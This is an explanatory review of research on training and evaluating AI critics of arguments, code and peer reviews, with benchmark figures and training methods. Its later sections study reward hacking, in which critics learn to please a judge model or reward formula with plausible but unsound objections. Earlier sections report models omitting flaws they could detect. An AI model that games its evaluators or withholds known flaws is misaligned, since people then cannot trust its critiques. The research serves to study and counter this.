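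LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the index. Another 20 per cent comes from ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't rate A and B together as more likely than A alone. The last 20 per cent comes from DTBench, which asks multiple-choice questions about decisions in which an agent must account for copies of itself or accurate predictions of what it will do. The ceiling is 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two, which makes the ceiling for the whole index about 91.

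Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index as of 10 August 2026, at 73.6, give or take 2.1. Two-fifths of the index comes from ACCoRD and DTBench, which have nothing to do with critiques. Opus 5 must have scored at least about 56 on LMCA, because it would have needed that to reach 73.6 even with full marks on the other two. Cooper and colleagues say the best models are still well below the ceiling on LMCA but have almost reached it on DTBench.

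Index scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027. Because models are improving this quickly, the Aunt Dahlia rating illustrates how a judge model can go wrong but is a poor guide to how often the best current models do.

### From judging objections to writing them

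The LMCA part of the index measures only how well models judge critiques. A model that recognises the flaw in premise 2 when someone points it out might not have found it on its own.

Cooper and colleagues describe a way to test this with the same data. One model writes a new critique of a position text that already has several rated critiques. A second model scores the new critique, using the rubric and the existing critiques with their ratings. They say this produces fairly accurate ratings and hope to add such a test to the index. The results would depend on the second model, though, because a judge like the untrained Qwen would give high scores to plausible objections that fail.

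The nearest evidence on writing comes from a different task, testing definitions. Philosophers often do this by looking for a counterexample, a case that the definition gets wrong. For *The Counterexample Game* (2026), Drucker and Mahowald had one copy of a model repeatedly attack definitions of 20 concepts this way while another copy repaired them. Experts judged many of the counterexamples invalid. A critic can understand the task and still give an invalid counterexample, for instance by describing a case that the definition handles correctly. If the second copy then changes a sound definition to deal with that case, it may make the definition worse.

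## Training models to give better critiques

Developers can train a model to write better critiques if they have a way to tell which critiques are good. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own critiques, each gets a score called the reward, and training makes the model more likely to write critiques like the high-scoring ones.

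The reward can come from an answer key for a maths problem, but the councillor's case for Sunday opening has no answer key, so the reward has to come from people or another model. A critic may then learn to get higher rewards without getting better at finding flaws. It therefore matters who judged the trained critic, as well as who supplied the reward.

### Early critics of summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) fine-tuned language models on human-written critiques of short summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game.

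To test whether the training had worked, Saunders and colleagues showed labellers eight of the model's critiques of a summary. These labellers found about 50 per cent more faults than labellers working alone. The assisted labellers might have accepted bad critiques, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate flaw and record what it was. Labellers found the deliberate flaw 45 per cent of the time with the model's help and 27 per cent without it. The people who wrote these summaries judged about 70 per cent of the labellers' critiques valid, whether or not the labellers had the model's help.

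Most of the additional faults were minor, and many were things the summary had left out. The model's critiques were still less helpful than human ones.

Saunders and colleagues then looked for flaws that a model could detect but didn't mention. They had trained the same model to estimate the probability that a summary was flawed, and they used it to choose the better of two summaries in two ways. In the first, they chose the summary with the lower estimated probability of a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, people judged how serious the criticisms were, and the researchers chose the summary with the less serious one. The probabilities led to better choices than the critiques, and the gap showed no sign of shrinking in larger models.

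They conclude that models leave some of their relevant knowledge out of their critiques. The model may instead have learned some general sign of a poor summary, such as vagueness, and had no particular flaw to report. In either case, an author who asks a model whether an argument is sound may get a warning that is missing from the model's comments. These were 2022 models, though, and the gap between models' judgments and their critiques may be quite different now.

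Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticises code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these ratings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

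The planted-flaw test can also be used to train critics. A rater who already knows about a serious bug can easily tell whether a critique caught it. Without a known bug, raters have trouble checking obscure claims and noticing what a critique missed. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on code without planted bugs, the raters agreed with each other less, and the critics were much worse, as judged by GPT-4 rather than people.

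People judged the main results. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, even though they spent about 50 minutes on a typical piece of code. On code with errors a language model had made naturally, raters preferred model critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. McAleese and colleagues roughly estimate that a model without this training would need 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to catch as many inserted bugs.

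### Bugs caught and bugs invented

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. In general, the models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, and longer critiques were more likely to contain both.

To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques of each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + *k* × number of passages criticised

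A higher *k* favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting is best, because that depends on how much false alarms harm the people using the critiques.

CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT but more than people did. When contractors could delete or edit CriticGPT's comments, the resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs. In the later trial, teaching assistants similarly filtered a model's suggestions before students saw them.

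McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed 24 per cent of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When people rated "flawless" answers again without a critique, they lowered the rating that much only 6 per cent of the time.

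This suggests that a critic trained on code can find problems elsewhere. But the comparison favours CriticGPT, because the 24 per cent covers only answers it had flagged, and the raters had just read criticism of those answers. The figure also means that about three-quarters of the problems it reported were mistaken or too minor to change the rating much.

### Rewards from an answer key

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. If a question has a known answer, a program can calculate the reward instead.

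*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind *FLAWS*) trained a model to critique solutions to maths problems. An actor model solves a problem, a critic model says whether the solution is right and suggests improvements, and the actor tries again. The training updates only the critic.

An obvious way to train a critic is to reward it when the actor's second attempt is right. Critics trained this way became too cautious. They seldom led the actor to spoil a right answer, but they didn't get much better at helping it fix a wrong one. When the researchers gave the largest reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one, critics became too aggressive, and the actor changed more right answers too. The first reward made critics better at recognising right solutions but worse at recognising wrong ones, and the second had the opposite effect.

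Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic in two stages. In stage one, the critic gets a reward of 1 if its verdict on the actor's first attempt matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. In stage two, the reward is

*R* + *bV*

where *R* is 1 if the actor's second attempt is right, *V* is 1 if the critic's verdict on the first attempt was right, and *b* is a fixed weight. Another term penalises the critic for drifting too far from what it learned in stage one.

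The table shows the results on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, when the actor and critic were both versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Critic | Actor's final accuracy | Critic's verdicts that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.7% | – |
| Fine-tuned on example critiques | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| Rewarded through the actor's second attempt (CTRL, an earlier method) | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Trained in two stages | 58.4% | 85.2% |

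These gains were measured against the answer key, so a persuasive but mistaken critique couldn't raise the scores. The gains were smaller elsewhere. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice problems, the two-stage critic raised accuracy from 63.4 to 65.8 per cent. With its critiques, a much larger actor model improved only from 79.1 to 80.3 per cent on MATH problems.

A critic rewarded only based on revisions gets no direct signal about whether its criticism was true. The first stage addresses this problem, which also affects critiques of arguments.

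### Keeping a right answer under criticism

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains the model that receives the criticism. The model answers a science question, reads a comment on its answer, and answers again, and its reward depends on both answers. The comment may be a challenge, a request to check the answer, or a statement of agreement. It contains no scientific information, and its tone doesn't indicate whether the answer is right.

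| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

A reward based only on the second answer would be the same for a model that changed a right answer to a wrong one as for a model that was wrong both times. In a test on the larger model, which has nine billion parameters, this simpler reward produced almost no net improvement.

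With the full method, this model's accuracy after criticism rose from 45.4 to 55.6 per cent, averaged over questions in chemistry, biology and earth science. The questions had known answers, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model's reasoning.

However, the trained model abandoned right answers more often than before, on 4.6 per cent of questions instead of 2.7 per cent. It still came out ahead because it corrected wrong answers on 13.5 per cent of questions instead of 2.8 per cent. The increase in abandoned answers comes from an extra model that Xu and colleagues added at the end to consolidate the final answer. Without it, the trained model abandoned right answers on only 1.7 per cent of questions and corrected wrong ones on 8.1 per cent, so the reward itself did lead the model to abandon fewer right answers.

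This ability matters when a model revises a document, because a model that gave in too easily would rewrite the councillor's comparison in response to the mistaken objection about summer. But that objection comes with a plausible reason, and the comments in *ReCrit* don't, so a model that has learned to withstand "are you sure?" may still give in to a bad argument.

### Do these gains carry over to open arguments?

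There is little direct evidence. Xu and colleagues tested only questions with fixed answers and accept that open-ended tasks would need stronger judges.

Xi and colleagues tried one open-ended task, summarising news articles, and replaced the answer key with a reward model that scores summaries. The average score was 19.7 without a critic, 19.9 with an untrained critic and 20.8 with a trained one. The trained critic's ratings of the summaries also came much closer to the reward model's. But the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the final scores, and there were no human ratings. The results show that the critic learned what that reward model scores highly, which may not be what readers want.

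Revisions are also a less reliable signal for arguments than for maths, because an actor can make a weak argument look stronger by rewording it, but can't correct a wrong sum that way. If a reward model gave a higher score to a smoother, more hedged version of the councillor's paragraph, the critic would earn a reward for asking for caveats and polish, even if it never mentioned the new building.

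Training on checkable problems might still help indirectly, for instance by teaching a model to decide whether there is a flaw before describing one. CriticGPT's results outside code are the best evidence for this. But extended thinking, which companies probably train mainly on maths and programming, did little to improve models' judgement of critiques in Cooper and colleagues' 2025 tests.

### Learning from authors' replies

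Authors' replies to reviewers show which criticisms they accepted. *GOODPOINT* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, April 2026) used the reviews and replies for about 19,000 papers submitted to ICLR between 2020 and 2026. GPT-4.1 split the reviews into single points and labelled each one by whether the paper's authors agreed with it and whether they promised to act on it, in a revision or in future work. A point counted as a success if they did both.

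Mun and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to imitate successful points. They then used preference training, which takes pairs of reviews of the same paper and makes the model more likely to produce the better one. In some pairs, the worse review contained more points that had failed with the paper's authors. In others, it contained good points that GPT-5 mini had made generic, vague, inaccurate, trivial or rude.

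| Result | Qwen3-8B before training | After both steps | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points predicted to succeed (judge models) | 8.0% | 14.7% | 37.9% |
| Points valid (authors) | 41.5% | 58.1% | 72.3% |
| Points authors would act on (authors) | 32.3% | 40.3% | 56.9% |
| Average rating for specificity (authors) | 2.89 | 3.50 | 4.42 |
| Average rating for helpfulness (authors) | 2.25 | 2.77 | 3.40 |

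Models made the judgments in the first row. The other rows come from 13 authors, mostly PhD students, who judged 192 comments on their own papers. The trained model's gains over the original in specificity and helpfulness are statistically significant, but its gains in validity and action aren't. The evidence that training made the comments more specific is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them correct more often.

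Gemini 3 Flash, which did not have this training, did better on every measure. An author who can use a stronger general model would gain more from it than from a small model with special training.

Training also reduced the average number of points Qwen3-8B made per review, from about 21 to 4.15 after the imitation step and 5.71 after preference training. Human reviewers averaged 5.66. GPT-5.2 also made about 21 points per review, Gemini about 11, and Llama 3.1 8B about 12.

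Mun and colleagues tested whether the models raised important points by comparing their points with criticisms that several reviewers had made and the paper's authors had accepted. They sampled five points per paper from each model so that long reviews had no advantage, and a judge model decided what matched. The imitation step doubled precision from 0.069 to 0.138, slightly above GPT-5.2's 0.130, and raised recall from 0.084 to 0.112. But an author would normally read the whole review, and the original model's 21 points might cover more real flaws than the trained model's four.

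### What authors are willing to accept

The labels in *GOODPOINT* are less certain than the high agreement and accuracy figures make them look. Two people labelled the same 111 points and agreed 87.4 per cent of the time on whether the authors had accepted the criticism, but their kappa was 0 because the labels were so lopsided that the two would have agreed about as often by chance. GPT-4.1's 93.6 per cent accuracy on this label is also less impressive if nearly every point has the same one. The "accepted" labels are probably mostly correct, but the "rejected" labels may not be.

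Authors also have reasons to accept the wrong criticisms, because the reviewers they are replying to help decide whether the conference takes their paper. They can safely agree to run another experiment or define a symbol, but they have a strong incentive to dispute an objection that would get the paper rejected, even if it is right. If the councillor's replies were the training data, the comment on "no-brainer" would probably count as a success, and the comment about the new building might count as a failure. A model trained on such data could learn to make criticisms that are easy to accept.

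The results give slight evidence of this. After the imitation step, the model made more points that were predicted to succeed but matched none of the accepted criticisms shared by several reviewers. The added points were mostly requests for experiments on more datasets, which GPT-4 also made unusually often in Liang and colleagues' study. After preference training, they also included criticisms of the theory and requests for ablations.

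Mun and colleagues accept that deadlines, community norms and the incentives of a rebuttal affect what authors write. They suggest expert audits or data on actual revisions as better signals. Wu and colleagues list another system that learns from rebuttals, RbtAct, so this problem isn't unique to *GOODPOINT*.

### A judge trained on expert ratings

In August 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reported an attempt to train a judge model on the expert ratings in LMCA, the dataset of critiques of position texts.

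The model, Qwen 3.6-27B, reads a position text and a critique and gives a digit from 0 to 9 without writing any reasoning. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word or digit, so the researchers could use the average of the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities, as the rating. If the model assigns a probability of 60 per cent to 7 and 40 per cent to 8, the rating is 7.4.

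Training shifts the model's probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. This penalizes near misses only slightly, which makes sense because the experts are unsure too. It also stops the model from rating a middling critique by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9. The experts only have to give ratings, which takes them far less time than writing example answers.

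The test also used the expert ratings, but for critiques that the model hadn't trained on. The model's ranking error fell in all five ways of dividing the data. Training closed about half of the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, and the trained model was often as good as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The biggest improvement was in scoring bad critiques. Before training, the model scored 29 per cent of the 58 worst model-written critiques at 0.9 or higher. After training, it scored none of them that high, nor any of the worst human-written critiques. But the sample is small, so a judge that overrates 5 per cent of such critiques would still have about a one in twenty chance of overrating none of the 58.

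### Style or substance?

The judge might have learned to recognise the style of language models instead of bad arguments. Model-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak, so the judge would score better by marking down everything that sounds like a language model.

The researchers had the critiques reworded to test whether the trained judge had just memorised the wording. The judge kept its advantage over the original model, so it hadn't. When they translated the critiques into Mandarin, the trained judge did better than the original model in three of the five divisions of the data and worse in the other two.

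They suspected that they had stopped training too early, and trained one version for longer. A lower ranking error is better.

| Passes through the training data | Ranking error in English | Ranking error in Mandarin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| 3 | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| 12 | 0.053 | 0.055 |

Twelve training passes nearly removed the difference between the languages and halved the original error, even though this version was trained on fewer critiques (262 instead of 343). But the experiment used a division where the Mandarin result had already improved after three passes, so it doesn't show that longer training would fix the two divisions where that result had got worse.

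Rewording and translation also leave many features of a critique unchanged, such as its length, the order of its points and the type of objection it makes. A harder test would use pairs of critiques that differ in only one step, which makes one succeed and the other fail. Even a judge that passed this test might have learned one person's standards, since Emery Cooper supplied most of the ratings in LMCA.

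### Practice at reconstructing arguments

Critical-thinking courses often have students list an argument's premises, including the unstated ones, before they evaluate it. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, tested in March 2026 whether the same exercise helps language models. For the library proposal, the list might be:

1. Northside began Sunday opening in March.
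2. Its lending rose by 20 per cent.
3. Sunday opening caused the rise. (unstated)
4. Sunday opening would have the same effect at the other branches. (unstated)
5. So lending would rise by a fifth across the city.

Once premise 3 is on the page, a critic can ask what supports it.

The training signal comes mainly from another model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reconstructed 3,175 arguments from debate handbooks, newspaper columns and other sources. About half of the arguments were written by language models. Claude translated each reconstruction into formal logic so that a program could check that the conclusion followed, and then compared the result with the original text. If either check failed, it tried again. The finished reconstructions averaged about eight premises, and 41 per cent of the premises were unstated in the original.

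The logic check is weaker than it sounds. Most everyday arguments don't prove their conclusions, so the method adds a premise of the form "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true", which guarantees that the conclusion follows. If the original inference was bad, the added premise is false, and the critic still has to identify it as false.

Ryu and colleagues trained small models on the reconstructions and then on seven existing tests, such as choosing the unstated assumption behind an argument and deciding whether a legal argument is correct. They scored the models against each test's own answers. Qwen3-8B did better on all seven tests with the reconstructions than without them. Most of the gains were small, but its score on legal arguments rose from 54.7 to 62.9.

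The results were less consistent without the training on each test. A four-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions improved on five tests and got worse on two. On legal arguments, its score fell from 65.4 to 61.8.

None of the seven tests requires a written critique, so these gains are only indirect evidence of how well the models critique arguments. Ryu and colleagues also found that including fallacious arguments in the training data made the results worse, so they left those arguments out. They explain that most arguments in the tests contain no fallacies. The tests were therefore poorly suited to showing whether a model had learned to spot broken reasoning.

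### Learning to please the judge

Another way to get a reward is to score several qualities of a critique and combine the scores. Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) trained models to write peer reviews this way in *REMOR*. According to Wu and colleagues, the qualities include criticism, relevance and actionable suggestions. One version used weights chosen to match human judgments of reviews, and the other weighted every quality equally.

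Both versions earned more than twice the average reward of human reviews. But training had raised that reward, so the result mainly shows that the models learned to satisfy the formula, not that they found twice as many flaws. Taechoyotin and Acuna describe the best AI and human reviews as comparable in quality, and say the main difference is that their models avoid writing reviews as bad as the worst human ones.

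The weights based on human judgments also penalised features usually associated with strong reviews, and the equally weighted reward produced more substantive feedback. Matching people's preferences more closely therefore doesn't guarantee a better reward.

A model is reward hacking when it raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. It can do this without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose a model writes 100 objections, of which 10 are sound. A judge model gives high scores to all 10 sound objections and to nine of the 90 unsound ones. The judge is right about 91 of the 100 objections, but almost half of the 19 it rewards are unsound.

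Training then makes both sound objections and plausible but unsound ones more common. If the unsound ones are easier to write, the model may come to write mostly those. An objection such as "your premise already assumes the conclusion" can be made against almost any argument, and a judge has to read carefully to see where it fails, as Claude Opus 4 showed with Aunt Dahlia. The judge's original error rate also no longer predicts how often it will be wrong, because that rate was measured on objections from models that had not been trained to convince that judge.

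The form of a critique can mislead a judge in the same way. Yang and colleagues' expert prompt made Gemma give reasons for far more of its criticisms, but nobody checked whether the criticisms were right. Training with a judge that rewards stated reasons could lead a model to give more of them without making its criticisms more accurate.

McAleese and colleagues warn that style also affects which critiques human raters prefer. This is one reason they gave their raters a known bug to look for.

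*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* proposes using the expert-trained judge's scores to train a model to write critiques, but warns that reward hacking is likely to be a major challenge. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment yet. Training would almost certainly raise the judge's scores, so experts would need to rate a fresh sample of the critiques without knowing which came from the trained model. If the judge's scores rose and the experts' didn't, the model would have learned to exploit the judge.

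Researchers could also borrow from work on code and maths by planting flaws in some training documents and basing part of the reward on finding them. They could include sound documents too, and penalise the model for reporting a serious flaw in them. McAleese and colleagues had contractors look for bugs that the current critic sometimes missed, and twice replaced that critic with a newer one. Experts could similarly look for bad critiques that a judge rates highly and add them to its training data.
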